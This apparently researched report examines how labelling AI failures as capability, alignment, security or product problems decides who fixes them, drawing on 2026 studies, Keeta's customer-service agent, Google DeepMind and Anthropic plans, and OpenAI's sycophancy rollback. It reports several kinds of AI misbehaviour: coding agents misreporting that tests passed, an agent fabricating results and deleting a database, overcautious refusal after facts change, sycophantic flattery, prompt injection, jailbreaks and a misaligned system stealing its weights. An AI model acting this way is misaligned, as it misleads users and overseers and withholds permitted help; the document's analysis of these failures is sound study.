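# How Calling an AI Failure a Capability or an Alignment Problem Decides Who Works on It

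## What the labels mean and what follows from them

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train a model on a very large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and keep to certain rules. Some also turn the model into an AI agent by connecting it to tools, so that it can run programs, edit files or browse the web over many steps. Models and agents fail often, and failures with different causes can look identical from the outside. An answer may contain a false sentence because the model lacked the knowledge, because its training rewarded a confident tone, because someone rigged a web page it read, or because a search tool returned the wrong file.

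People who build, study and regulate AI systems classify failures as capability limits, alignment faults, robustness gaps, security holes or product bugs. The choice matters because companies already have teams, funders have programmes and governments have reporting rules under those names. Routing, meaning the assignment of a failure to a team, a budget and a reporting duty, often starts from the failure's label. The owner of a failure is the team or body that others expect to fix it and answer for it.

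### Definitions

In a capability failure the model could not do the task, because it lacked the knowledge, skill or information. In an alignment failure the model could have behaved as intended but acted on a different aim or rule. (Some grant-makers use a stricter notion, the competent violation: a breach of the developer's rules in which the model effectively pursues a goal, as opposed to a blunder.)

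Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave alignment this narrow sense in 2018. He called an AI aligned with the person it works for when it is trying to do what that person wants. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he called this property "intent alignment". He had earlier compared an aligned AI to a human assistant doing their best. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, or buy apples for someone who prefers oranges, and still be aligned, because the mistake comes from what they don't know. Teaching them more would make them a better assistant without making them more aligned. Rohin Shah, another researcher, described Christiano's definition as separating motivation from competence. Evaluators now often make a related distinction between capability (what a model can do) and propensity (what it tends to do).

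That second line is useful because a tester can measure both sides of it. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) put each question to a model several times, counted it as solvable if the model got it right more than half the time, and then recorded whether the model answered or declined. Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered questions it could not solve in 20% of cases and declined questions it could solve in 3.4%.

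Nobody has a comparable way to measure "trying". Testers infer a model's aim from its behaviour when it had the relevant information, could use it under other conditions, and did something else. The inference also requires a minimum level of ability. Christiano allowed that talk of alignment stops making much sense for very weak systems. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026), which tests whether agents work out what a project really requires, found that small open models scored near zero and attributed this to "a capability floor rather than a specification gap".

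A robustness failure occurs when a model behaves as intended on ordinary inputs but not on unusual or hostile ones. The usual example is the jailbreak, an input a user writes to make a model break its developer's rules. When OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude models alongside its own, it described the jailbreak tests as measuring the "general robustness of trained-in safeguards". It had a separate score for hallucinations, which are plausible false statements that a model presents as fact. A security vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker cross a boundary, for example to reach another user's data. A common way to do this is prompt injection, in which a third party plants text that an agent reads and obeys as an instruction.

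Reliability is the loosest of these terms. A reliability problem usually means that a model can do a task and mostly does, but goes wrong on some ordinary runs. *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) covers cases where the model gives a wrong answer with no warning signal. The paper places these outside misalignment because the model attempts the task in good faith, and it takes its remedy from control engineering, which aims to detect faults before they do damage. A product bug is a fault in the software around the model, such as a tool or the harness (the program that passes tool output back to the model).

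Published work does not keep to these boundaries. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as any breakdown that shows up when a developer corrects or pushes back against an agent. This includes plainly faulty code, which accounts for 17.82% of the paper's episodes. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) lists alignment as one of several "capability dimensions", and the category covers agents that fabricate information to finish a task. Readers can therefore infer little about a failure's cause from the word "misalignment" until they find the paper's definition.

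### One false report, four explanations

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair a payment form. The agent edits the code and reports that the form is fixed and all tests pass, but the tests never ran. At least four explanations fit these facts.

The agent may have lost track during a long session and treated the output of a test run from before the edit as current, which is a capability failure. It is an alignment failure if the record was intact and the agent could have said, if asked, that no test had run, but it wrote the sentence that closes the task anyway. If a stranger contributed a file to the project with a line telling agents to report success, and the agent obeyed it, the company has a security problem. If the agent did call the test tool, but the tool crashed and the harness returned an old "passed" message that the agent repeated, the company has a product bug.

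| Label | Likely owner | Likely fix | Likely report | Check that singles it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Team that trains the model for coding | More training on long sessions; better handling of tool output | Benchmark score at release | Restate the record just before the final report; the false claim disappears |
| Alignment | Alignment or post-training team | Change what training rewards; monitor reports | Section on model behaviour in the system card, the developer's account of tests and risks at release | Restate the record; the false claim persists, and varies with the incentive |
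| Security | Security team | Isolate untrusted text; cut permissions | Vulnerability notice to affected customers | Remove the planted text and rerun; the false claim disappears |
| Product bug | Engineers of the tool or harness | Patch the tool | Changelog or status page | Compare the raw log of the test process with what the agent received |

The owners here are the ones that the labels suggest, and a given company may divide the work differently.

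Coding agents' reports often contain false or unsupported claims, but few of these misstate what the agent did or what a check showed. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real sessions with the record of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. Of 339 claims that agents withdrew after users challenged them, 69.3% overstated what genuine work had achieved, while only 21 misstated the result of a check and 13 misstated the agent's actions. In one case an agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done". In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents ran some kind of test in 99.7% of cases and the project's own test suite in 85.0%.

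In the realistic version of the example, then, tests ran, but on different code. In four of six unsupported reports in *AgentSWE* (2026), agents that had to build other agents vouched for code that had never run in its final form. In one of the four, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, reported that its final program worked, but the delivered file differed from every version it had tested. This makes the line between capability and alignment harder to draw, since one would expect a half-true report both from an agent that lost track of what it had tested and from one that exaggerated it.

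The checks in the table take more work as one moves up from the bottom. Reading the raw log is enough to identify a product bug. Removing outside text and rerunning can identify an injection, but it takes repeated runs, because models give different outputs on the same input and a single clean run proves little. Telling a capability failure from an alignment failure is harder. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers a test design for this. It gives the agent the relevant facts, such as a tool message that a file does not exist, and checks whether the agent still claims success. Each of its 1,532 tasks comes in two versions with identical facts, one neutral and one that adds pressure, a reward, an unchecked gap or a conflict between goals. On coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented the facts in 1.60% of neutral runs and 31.70% of the others.

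Missing information cannot explain that difference, because both versions contain the same information. The difference does point to propensity, though not conclusively, because extra text may distract a model as well as change what it is inclined to do. A second AI model did the judging, and its judgments matched those of human volunteers on 97% of a sample of 100. A further step is to test honesty directly, as Anthropic does with models that generate statements they believe to be false.

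Real incidents seldom allow such experiments. Xu and colleagues mention a user of Replit, an AI coding platform, who reported that its agent had fabricated test results and deleted a production database. An outsider has only the user's account and cannot rerun the event. Yang and colleagues could not rebuild the original working environments from their transcripts either. They could compare claims with tool records to find mismatches but not to explain them, and for 56 of 395 claims they could not tell whether there was a mismatch. Tang and colleagues, who had 20,574 sessions, found inaccurate self-reporting in 22.58% of episodes, and in 48.17% of those the log did not show the cause. Good outcomes raise the same difficulty. As *AgentAbstain* (2026) points out, if a tool error stops an agent from doing harm, nobody can credit the model's judgement.

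### Testing for comprehension before blaming the policy

In *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, Choi and Kwon (2026) try to check whether a model failed to understand a situation or understood it and stuck to its rule. They study what they call brittle safety, in which a model keeps following a safety rule after the situation has changed so that the rule now causes harm. For example, waiting for a human is normally the cautious response to an odd process on a file server, but it becomes the harmful choice once it is clear that the process is encrypting the files.

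They took 351 dilemmas from PacifAIst, a multiple-choice safety benchmark, and appended to each a short update that made the previously correct action harmful. The available actions stayed the same. Their main measure is a conditional probability:

brittle safety rate = P(model keeps its old choice after the update | model chose correctly before it)

The rate averaged 32.4% across twelve models. It averaged 15.1% on everyday commonsense questions that Choi and Kwon altered in the same way, so a general difficulty with updates does not explain the whole effect.

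The models may still have misread the safety updates in particular. To test this, Choi and Kwon collected 121 failed written answers from eleven of the models and had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, mark whether each answer explicitly took the update into its reasoning. Every failed answer from ten of the models did, compared with 59% of those from the eleventh, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Of all the failed answers, 76% also stated that the model would refuse this kind of action whatever the circumstances. Choi and Kwon conclude that the ten models understood the updates but let their policy override that understanding, and that Llama 3.1 8B failed because it lacked the capability.

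The conclusion about the ten is reasonable, but the check only measures whether a model acknowledges the update in writing. A model can restate a fact without the fact affecting its choice, and its written reasoning may not be the process that produced its answer. The human audit is also limited. One author reviewed twelve answers from three models and agreed with the automatic judge on 47 of 48 labels, but the judge had marked all twelve as acknowledging the update. The audit therefore didn't test whether the judge recognises a failure to comprehend, the label that sets Llama 3.1 8B apart.

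That model's case is weaker than the split between 100% and 59% suggests. Its share rests on 27 answers, a count obtained by subtracting the other models' counts from the total. Some of its failures were bare refusals such as "I cannot provide a response", which mention nothing at all. The model might not have followed the scenario, or it might have a refusal habit so broad that it refuses before engaging with the scenario. The commonsense control points towards the habit. There Llama 3.1 8B kept its old answer 21.8% of the time, about as often as the much larger Llama 3.3 70B (22.1%), but on the safety items its rate was 77.6%. A model that could not take in updates should have done badly on both. However, the commonsense updates may have been easier to read, since Choi and Kwon required them to be unambiguous, so the question remains open.

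Another of their results shows how much a label can depend on who applies it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated the update as fabricated or manipulative in 67% of its 21 failures. Choi and Kwon regard this as wariness applied too broadly, partly because the model showed none of it on the commonsense questions. Someone who defends agents against prompt injection might regard the same answers as a successful defence, since the model could not verify the update. Choi and Kwon concede that their measure may overlap with justified scepticism, and that a model which accepts updates more readily may be easier to manipulate.

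The proposed remedy depends on the diagnosis. For models that refuse whatever the circumstances, Choi and Kwon propose further training on examples in which the facts change. For Claude, they propose recalibrating its suspicion. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) makes a similar diagnosis of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. GPT-4o was instructed to report only what each document stated, but it summarised some documents as claiming the opposite. The paper argues that the model understood the instruction and that a priority from alignment training overrode it. If this is right, more practice at summarising would not help.

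Some engineering fixes would work whether a failure is labeled a capability or an alignment problem. Choi and Kwon also built 24 scenarios in which an agent's cautious action does damage, and tested four automatic safeguards on them. The three that were given only the action caught none of the 24. The one that was also given the state of the world caught all of them, without blocking any correct intervention. Choi and Kwon call this result an upper bound because the safeguard had the same clues as the agent.

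### From the label to what nobody measures

A failure's label tends to suggest which group should own it. That group judges its progress by some metric, and money, staff and computing time tend to go to whatever improves that metric. The label also tends to determine which reporting duty applies, if any. Some part of the original failure is usually left out of both the metric and the report.

If the false test report is labeled a capability problem, the coding team measures the share of tasks the agent completes and works to raise it, and the system card gives the new score. Users do gain something, because an agent that completes more tasks has fewer failures to misreport. But nobody has measured what the agent writes when it fails, which was the subject of the original complaint. Yang and colleagues recommend scoring the report separately from the task because an agent can describe unfinished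 work accurately and successful work falsely.

Each of the other labels also leaves part of the failure unaddressed. An alignment team that reduces deliberate misreporting in controlled tests may do nothing for an agent that loses its place after three hours. A security team that blocks the planted line has closed a real hole, but the agent is still willing to vouch for tests without evidence. Engineers who repair the test tool will close the ticket, and nobody will be responsible for finding out why the agent accepted a "passed" message that predated its own edit.

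The evidence that yardsticks matter in this way is suggestive at best. In the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, the overall rate of breakdowns per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Wrong diagnoses and faulty code made up a falling share of those breakdowns, while the share of broken constraints and inaccurate self-reports rose. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards may favour what is easy to score, such as code that passes tests. The figures are consistent with that explanation but don't establish it, because the mix of models and tools changed over the same months. The rise in inaccurate self-reports is also not statistically significant within either of the two kinds of coding tool, though the rise in broken constraints is significant in both.

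Some links in this sequence are also easier for an outsider to check than others. A company may publish which team handles which failure, and an outsider can read in the law what a developer must report. Neglect is rarely documented, so outsiders have to infer it from a missing test, budget line or disclosure, but the work may exist without being public.

### Does the routing choose the label?

The sequence, in which someone identifies the kind of failure and that determines who owns it, may run in reverse. An organization may already know which team has spare capacity, which fix is cheapest, or which disclosure it would like to avoid, and pick the label accordingly. In the payment-form example, calling the failure a product bug leads to a patch within days and a line in a changelog, while calling it an alignment failure raises questions about every other report the agent has written.

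When Christiano proposed his narrow definition of alignment, one reason he gave was that the wider one included subproblems he thought were much less urgent. In the discussion that followed, Wei Dai objected that the definition moved problems Dai considered crucial into the "competence" half, which implied that they mattered less. Christiano agreed that one should not use a definition to raise or lower the priority of research, and said he should not have given that reason. He kept the definition because he thought it useful to discuss conceptually different problems separately. So a judgement about priority helped shape the label, but the label also had an independent justification, and both may often be true of the same decision.

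Evidence could still show, in particular cases, whether a label came from a diagnosis or from the routing. The most direct evidence would be whether anyone at the company ran a check of the kind in the table before labelling the ticket, or whether the label and the owner were assigned together. Outsiders rarely see tickets, but they can sometimes see what happens to labels when a company reorganises its teams or a new reporting rule takes effect. If similar failures start to get a different label, and nobody has learned anything new about their causes, the routing is probably determining the label. Comparing companies also helps. Two companies that run the same checks on the same failure should choose similar labels if they are going by the evidence, and labels that match their own departments if they are not.

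The cleanest test of a company's labels may be to have independent experts label the same failures without knowing who would have to fix them, but experts often disagree with each other too. Two researchers working with Tang labelled the causes of the same 100 breakdowns and gave exactly the same answer 65% of the time, though neither had a budget or a reporting duty at stake. A company whose label differs from an outsider's may therefore have read a hard case differently. That explanation would be much less plausible if the company's labels differed repeatedly and always assigned the failure to the cheaper team.

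## Which team and release check takes the failure inside an AI company

Some companies check the cause of a failure before they assign it to anyone. Keeta, a food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan, does this for the AI agent that handles its after-sales customer service in Saudi Arabia, Brazil, Hong Kong and four Gulf states. The agent first ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which Keeta has been replacing with a smaller model of its own. Keeta retrains the smaller model on its failures with real customers. As Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) explain in *CARE*, Keeta therefore has to decide before every round of training which failures the model should learn from and which someone else should fix.

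### From a bad conversation to a repair

The agent follows written procedures that Keeta supplies with each conversation and uses tools to look up orders, pay refunds and transfer customers to human staff. A failure can come from the procedures, the tools or the model itself.

Keeta first checks whether something went wrong. An outside AI model screens conversations around the clock and ranks them by suspicion. It does not see which model handled a conversation or how earlier checks scored it, so it must judge the content. A poor customer rating can raise the suspicion score but cannot establish a failure. For the cases that Keeta selects, one stage writes up the evidence and a separate reviewer challenges the write-up. Only confirmed failures go further, and the remaining cases are classed as expected behavior, inconclusive, or a breakdown of the review itself.

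One conversation from 1 August 2026 shows why this step comes first. A customer in Saudi Arabia wanted a refund for an order cancelled because the courier was late. The agent never gave a refund status, and the customer then saw a card for an order from a different merchant. The tool that identifies the order had returned nothing, and in that situation Keeta's procedure allows the agent only to ask the customer to pick the order. The first review rejected the analysis, and the second, after corrections, classed the conversation as expected behavior. If Keeta had trained on the conversation as a failure, it would have taught the model to break the procedure.

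Once a failure is confirmed, Keeta looks for its cause. It collects the whole conversation, the results the tools actually returned, the instructions in force and any recent changes to them. Where it can, it then reruns the case, varying the model, the instructions and the tools independently. If the failure disappears when only the tool changes, the tool is the likely cause. If it recurs with the same instructions and working tools, the model is the likely cause. Jiang and colleagues warn that a procedure that changed just before a failure did not necessarily cause it, and that a lack of similar examples in training does not by itself explain an error.

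The table lists the causes that Jiang and colleagues distinguish and the repair for each. The last column applies them to the agent from the previous section, which falsely reported that it had repaired and tested a payment form.

| Cause | What points to it | Where the case goes | The payment-form agent, for example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model behavior | The wrong decision recurs with the same context and valid tools | Retraining | The agent had the test record and still claimed a pass |
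| Procedure or prompt | The instructions are wrong, ambiguous or inconsistent | Revision of the instructions | The instructions told the agent to describe every edit as tested |
| Tool, harness or router | Components disagree about formats or about where a request should go | Software repair | The harness returned an old "passed" message |
| Judge or inspection | The verdict lacks support, or reviewers disagree | Recalibration of the judge; Keeta discards the label | The tests did run, and the reviewer overlooked the log |
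| Infrastructure | A timeout, a missing file or a failed write | Restoration of the service; no verdict on quality | The system never saved the log |

When the reruns cannot isolate a cause, Jiang and colleagues label the case "multi-cause" or "unknown" and hold it back from training. This is a useful safeguard because, if every failure must have a single cause, the people sorting failures will have to guess in the hard cases, and they may well choose a cause that sends the failure to whichever team can take the work.

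### Retraining a model for a tool's fault

A second conversation from the same day is harder to assign. A customer had paid for an order that the app never confirmed, and named the merchant. The tool returned a different order, which another merchant had delivered three days earlier, and the agent reported on that one. When the customer corrected it, the agent acknowledged that the customer meant a different order, but the card on the screen still showed the delivered one. The customer confirmed the card, and the conversation ended with a transfer to a human before anyone had looked up the right order.

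The reviewer confirmed this as a failure with high confidence. Responsibility is less clear, because the tool returned the wrong order three times, including after the correction. Jiang and colleagues note that the card reflects the state of the software as well as the model's choice, and they do not report which of the two Keeta blamed. Reruns could help identify the cause. If the agent handles the conversation well once the tool returns the right order, the tool is at least part of the cause. If GPT-5.4 notices the mismatch when it receives the same wrong order, Keeta's model could also be improved. Both results are possible.

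Suppose Keeta retrained the model and left the tool alone. The model might learn to rely less on the order the tool returns, which would help while the tool was broken. Once engineers repaired the tool, the same habit could lead the agent to rely less on correct orders. The lower failure rate would also give engineers less reason to look for the defect. Jiang and colleagues call this a self-confirming failure, since the system would count its adaptation to a fault as an improvement.

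Jiang and colleagues argue that this danger exists but don't measure it. Their experiments compare several ways of training on the same sorted failures, and none trains a model on unsorted ones. Over five rounds of retraining, the rate of confirmed failures on 559 simulated cases fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4, and satisfaction among real customers rose to about the same level as with GPT-5.4. But engineers also repaired the harness between versions, so the trend is not due to retraining alone. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't report how accurate the attribution is. An outside AI model helps with the attribution, and its errors pass into the training data.

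The order of events matters as much as the label. Keeta assigns each failed conversation by its earliest wrong decision, which Jiang and colleagues define as

t* = min { t : a_t ∉ A*(h_t, c) }

Here a_t is what the agent did at step t, h_t is everything it could see then, c is the set of instructions and tools in force, and A* is the set of acceptable actions. If the earliest defect is in a tool, the case goes to the engineers even when the model made mistakes later. The rule makes sense because the model based those later decisions on corrupted information, so it is unclear what it should have done instead. But if Keeta blamed the tool for the second conversation, no trainer would see that the model had kept the wrong order after an explicit correction.

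Keeta's scheme is good at separating the model from the software around it, but it does much less to separate capability failures from alignment failures, since both fall under "model behavior". Keeta has little practical need for the distinction, because it applies the same retraining method to both. Jiang and colleagues make an exception for failures that come from missing knowledge, for which they recommend other remedies, such as a revised procedure, new initial training data or target answers written by people. The scheme also has no category for attacks, so a conversation that went wrong because of planted text would have no obvious route to a security team.

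### How Google DeepMind and Anthropic divide the work

Developers of the most capable models also sort failures at the level of whole research programmes. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, present Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm, meaning harm large enough to significantly damage humanity. (The lead author is the Rohin Shah mentioned in the previous section.) They divide the risks into four areas:

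- **Misuse:** a user deliberately gets the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without knowing that it will.
- **Structural risks:** harm arises from the interaction of many people, organizations or AI systems, and changing any single one of them would not have prevented it.

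Shah and colleagues grouped risks that call for similar remedies, and they state that the areas overlap and do not cover everything. An overlap would occur, for example, if a misaligned system recruited a malicious person to help it steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Grouping risks by remedy is a reasonable way to plan research, but it makes the label a weak guide to the cause of any particular failure.

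The classification depends heavily on the word "knowingly", which Shah and colleagues interpret very broadly. A system counts as knowing the reason for its harmful output if the reason lies in the model or its training, so that the system could in principle predict it, even if it can't put the reason into words. A model that rejects loan applicants from minority groups because of a bias in its training is therefore misaligned, and so is one that flatters its users because raters rewarded agreement. But a system that jokes about death to someone at a funeral has made a mistake if nobody told it about the funeral.

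In the payment-form example, the stale message from the harness would probably make the false report a mistake. But if training had rewarded the agent for announcing success, the same report would count as misalignment, even if the agent had never considered whether to tell the truth. This reading makes misalignment a wider category than the word "knowingly" suggests, and mistakes a narrower one. It also implies a division of labor, because according to Shah and colleagues, examining the model is enough to assess misalignment on given inputs, while the other three areas also require looking at how people use it.

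They leave mistakes out of the plan. Their example is an agent that runs a power grid, does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, and burns it out by overloading it. Because nobody here is trying to cause harm, they expect standard safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well as it does for human errors. They say such practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, though they concede this is partly because their bar for "severe" is so high. They name four remedies: improving the model's capabilities, keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, adding "shields" that check whether an action is safe, and deploying in stages.

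The comparison with human error is weakened by the fact that thousands of copies of one model may make the same mistake on the same day, whereas human operators tend to make different mistakes at different times. Testing and staged deployment would still help, but the record of human institutions may be a poor guide to how much. Shah and colleagues also set aside smaller harms, while noting that they matter too. Most of the failures in this report, such as a wrong refund or an invented test result, are far below their threshold. For these, the first remedy on their list is a more capable model, which Google DeepMind has commercial reasons to build anyway.

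Anthropic has divided its research in several ways. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides it into capabilities, alignment capabilities and alignment science. Capabilities research makes models better at tasks in general. Alignment capabilities research develops training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless, and alignment science examines whether those methods work. The name "alignment capabilities" implies that better training techniques can produce good behavior. Under this division, the false test report would have belonged both to the people who train models to report honestly and to those who check whether the training worked.

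By May 2026 Anthropic was presenting its research by team, including Alignment, Interpretability (how models work internally), the Frontier Red Team (what the strongest systems can do) and Societal Impacts. Anthropic says its Engineering team builds the infrastructure and systems that make Claude reliable. Going by these descriptions, Engineering would handle an agent that fails on one ordinary run in twenty, and Alignment would handle one that misreports its work. An outsider could not tell which team would handle an agent that does both.

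Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap groups the company's safety goals under four headings. Security covers the theft, sabotage or manipulation of its models. Safeguards covers dangerous use of them, whether through its products or inside the company. Alignment means that models do not cause harm on their own initiative and behave consistently with the Constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Policy covers what governments should do. A jailbreak that extracts dangerous help falls under Safeguards, and a deliberate false report seems to fall under Alignment. An agent that simply lost track of which tests it had run is hard to place under any of the four. That is understandable in a roadmap for severe risks, and Anthropic may well handle such failures elsewhere, but readers can't tell from the company's public safety goals who is responsible for them.

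### The sycophancy rollback at OpenAI

When a company decides whether to release a model, it also assigns a failure to a team or leaves it without an owner. OpenAI has described one such decision in detail, though the account is the company's own and was published within days of the events. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

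OpenAI's early explanation is that several changes that had each looked beneficial combined badly. Developers train models partly with reward signals, scores that make highly rated answers more likely. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers.

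Before the launch, the update went through four kinds of check:

- **Offline evaluations** score a model on fixed sets of questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. The results generally looked good.
- **Hands-on testing** by internal experts, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", produced mixed results. Some testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but sycophancy was not on the list of things to look for, and some were more worried about its tone and style.
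- **Safety evaluations** could block a launch, but they mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also had evaluations of hallucination and deception, which it used more to track progress than to stop a release.
- **A/B tests** gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of others. They seemed to like it.

OpenAI then put good scores ahead of the unease of some of its experts and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong. The A/B test was a particularly poor check on this failure because it relied partly on users' ratings, the same kind of evidence that OpenAI thinks had pushed the model towards flattery in training. A model that has learned to win users' approval will tend to do well on such a test.

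Keeta came across a similar trap. One of its experimental training methods produced a model with a confirmed failure rate of 1.88%, slightly better than the version it went on to deploy. The model achieved this by passing customers to a human in the first turn, and it completed only 15.1% of the simulated cases. Keeta's release check caught the problem because it averages two measures:

S = ½ [simulation accuracy + (100 − failure rate)]

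The experimental model scored 56.61 and the deployed one 96.07. A candidate must at least match the current version on S. It is then compared with GPT-5.4 on real customers and needs a person's approval. Averaging can also hide a loss on one measure behind a gain on the other. The deployed version completed slightly fewer simulated cases than the one before it (94.10% against 95.17%).

OpenAI had already identified sycophancy as a problem but had no test for it that could hold up a launch. Staff had discussed it as a risk in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Researchers were also studying related issues, such as emotional reliance, but that work had not become part of the release process. In the same month, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind listed sycophancy as a form of misalignment.

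OpenAI began with a product fix. On the Sunday night after the launch, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began a full return to the earlier version. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI promised changes to training, more evaluations and more ways for users to test models before release. It also said that no single default personality could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

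In its second explanation, on 2 May 2025, OpenAI said its safety review would now formally treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as issues that can block a launch, even if it had only indirect measurements or testers' impressions, and even if A/B tests looked good. It also promised to announce smaller updates along with their known limitations. It had said little about this one because it expected the changes to be subtle.

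OpenAI changed the route after learning something about the cause, namely that user approval can mislead and that people were using ChatGPT for personal advice far more than a year earlier. This suggests that the change was not only for convenience. Still, the four behaviors do not share a cause. A model may hallucinate because it lacks knowledge, and flatter because training rewarded flattery. OpenAI grouped them because its release process had neglected all of them. The grouping gives a failure an owner before launch, without anyone first having to decide whether it is a capability or an alignment problem.

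The commitment is hard for outsiders to check because OpenAI set no thresholds, and decisions based on testers' impressions leave little public record. Stronger evidence would be a launch that OpenAI held back over one of these behaviors, or a system card stating the hallucination rate at which it would refuse to release a model. A system card that only reports a hallucination rate would also fit the old practice of tracking progress.

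### What companies publish

Published research gives some idea of which failures companies study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers used OpenAI's o3-mini to help identify 1,178 of these as work on safety and reliability, then searched titles and abstracts for keywords about high-risk subjects. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they divided credit for it among those institutions.

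On this measure, companies wrote about 1,527 papers and universities about 3,578. Only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers touched on the high-risk subjects, which include medicine, finance, persuasion and copyright. The companies' safety work concentrated on alignment and testing models before release. Only four papers in the whole collection dealt with moderation and filtering, the safeguards that companies place around a model rather than inside it.

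Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect the risks of deployed systems, and they list hallucination among the gaps, but their own counts weaken the case for hallucination. Under "accuracy", which covers hallucinations, coding errors and factual errors, they count 24 company papers and 28 university papers. Since universities published more than twice as many papers overall, companies gave this subject about double the share that universities did. Under "behavioral", which includes sycophancy, persuasion and reward hacking, they count 6 company papers and 16 university papers, or roughly 0.4% of each group's output. Both shares are small, so they do not show that companies in particular avoid these behavioral topics.

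The method probably misses relevant work as well. A paper on teaching models to admit uncertainty would not count under "accuracy" unless its title or abstract used one of the keywords. The count also leaves out system cards, where developers often report results on hallucination and other misbehavior. Strauss and colleagues attribute the pattern to commercial incentives and to a belief that the danger lies in the model itself, but a count of papers cannot separate these causes from simpler ones, such as a lack of data that companies are willing to share.

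They also argue that companies increasingly treat bias as a matter of a model's personality, to be studied before release, while academic researchers are more likely to see it as a statistical difference in how deployed systems treat groups of people. The companies' approach leads to more work on training. The academic approach requires records of real decisions about loans, jobs or patients, which outsiders seldom have. Google DeepMind's plan fits the companies' approach, since it classes a biased loan system as misaligned and says that examining the model is enough to assess misalignment.

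An earlier survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, covers only technical safety research done before deployment. Strauss and colleagues used its list of company papers and found the same shift in emphasis. In May 2026, Anthropic's research site listed 51 posts under Alignment, 38 under the Frontier Red Team, 35 under Interpretability and 28 under Engineering. This count is newer but cruder, because posts differ greatly in length and effort, and older teams have had more time to publish them.

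These counts do not show how many people or how much computing time a company assigns to each type of failure, such as hallucination or sycophancy. Publication may also be a poor guide to effort. Strauss and colleagues found signs of a general fall in public research between 2023 and 2024, which was steepest at Google DeepMind, possibly because the company now holds more back from competitors. Paper counts also miss routine repairs that remove a cause of failure, such as when Keeta's engineers fix the tool that returns the wrong order.

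## How grant-makers decide which failures to fund

Companies can keep their research priorities private, but grant-makers usually have to publish theirs so that applicants know what to propose. Several funders have therefore said which AI failures they will pay people to study, and some have explained why. One reason given is that grants should not pay for repairs that companies will make anyway as they build better models. A funder that reasons this way has to predict which failures companies will fix without its help, and it may base the prediction on the type of failure.

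### The call for competent violations

A clear example is Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025). Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, is a philanthropic funder whose causes include global health, biosecurity and AI safety. It expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months on 21 areas of technical research, mostly in grants of $50,000 to $5 million, and it took applications until 15 April 2025. This was a lot of money for the field. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, a news article, the same funder had paid for around $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects the year before, though the two figures may not cover the same kinds of work. (Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder.)

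The funder was mainly worried that AI systems might develop goals nobody gave them and harm people in the process. It said its list of 21 research areas leaned towards subjects its evaluators already knew and did not rank research by importance.

Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide to its request for proposals in technical AI safety, set out detailed rules for applicants. One of the funder's favorite areas, "Jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment", dealt with inputs that lead a model to break its developer's rules. Proposals had to focus on violations in which the model competently pursues an undesirable goal, with or without an instruction to do so. Inputs on which models "merely hallucinate", misunderstand, make a mistake or get derailed while pursuing a harmless goal did not qualify.

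Open Philanthropy acknowledged that there is no clear line between competent and incompetent violations. It described competent ones roughly as actions that accomplish a goal, or are optimized for one, at several points in time or across variations in the situation. It therefore preferred studies of agents, whose actions over many steps reveal more about a goal than a single answer can. Its stated reason for the distinction was that it expected incompetent failures to "resolve over time" as developers made their models more generally capable.

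Most jailbreak research sets a lower bar, usually counting a test as successful if the model complies with a forbidden request or answers one question wrongly. Open Philanthropy also preferred violations of rules that developers had clearly tried to enforce, since these show how well training can instill a rule. It was less interested in rules that appear only in the prompt, which most research on prompt injection examines. It cared more about ordinary inputs that accidentally trigger misbehavior than about inputs that tell a model to do harm, and described this as an interest in safety more than in security.

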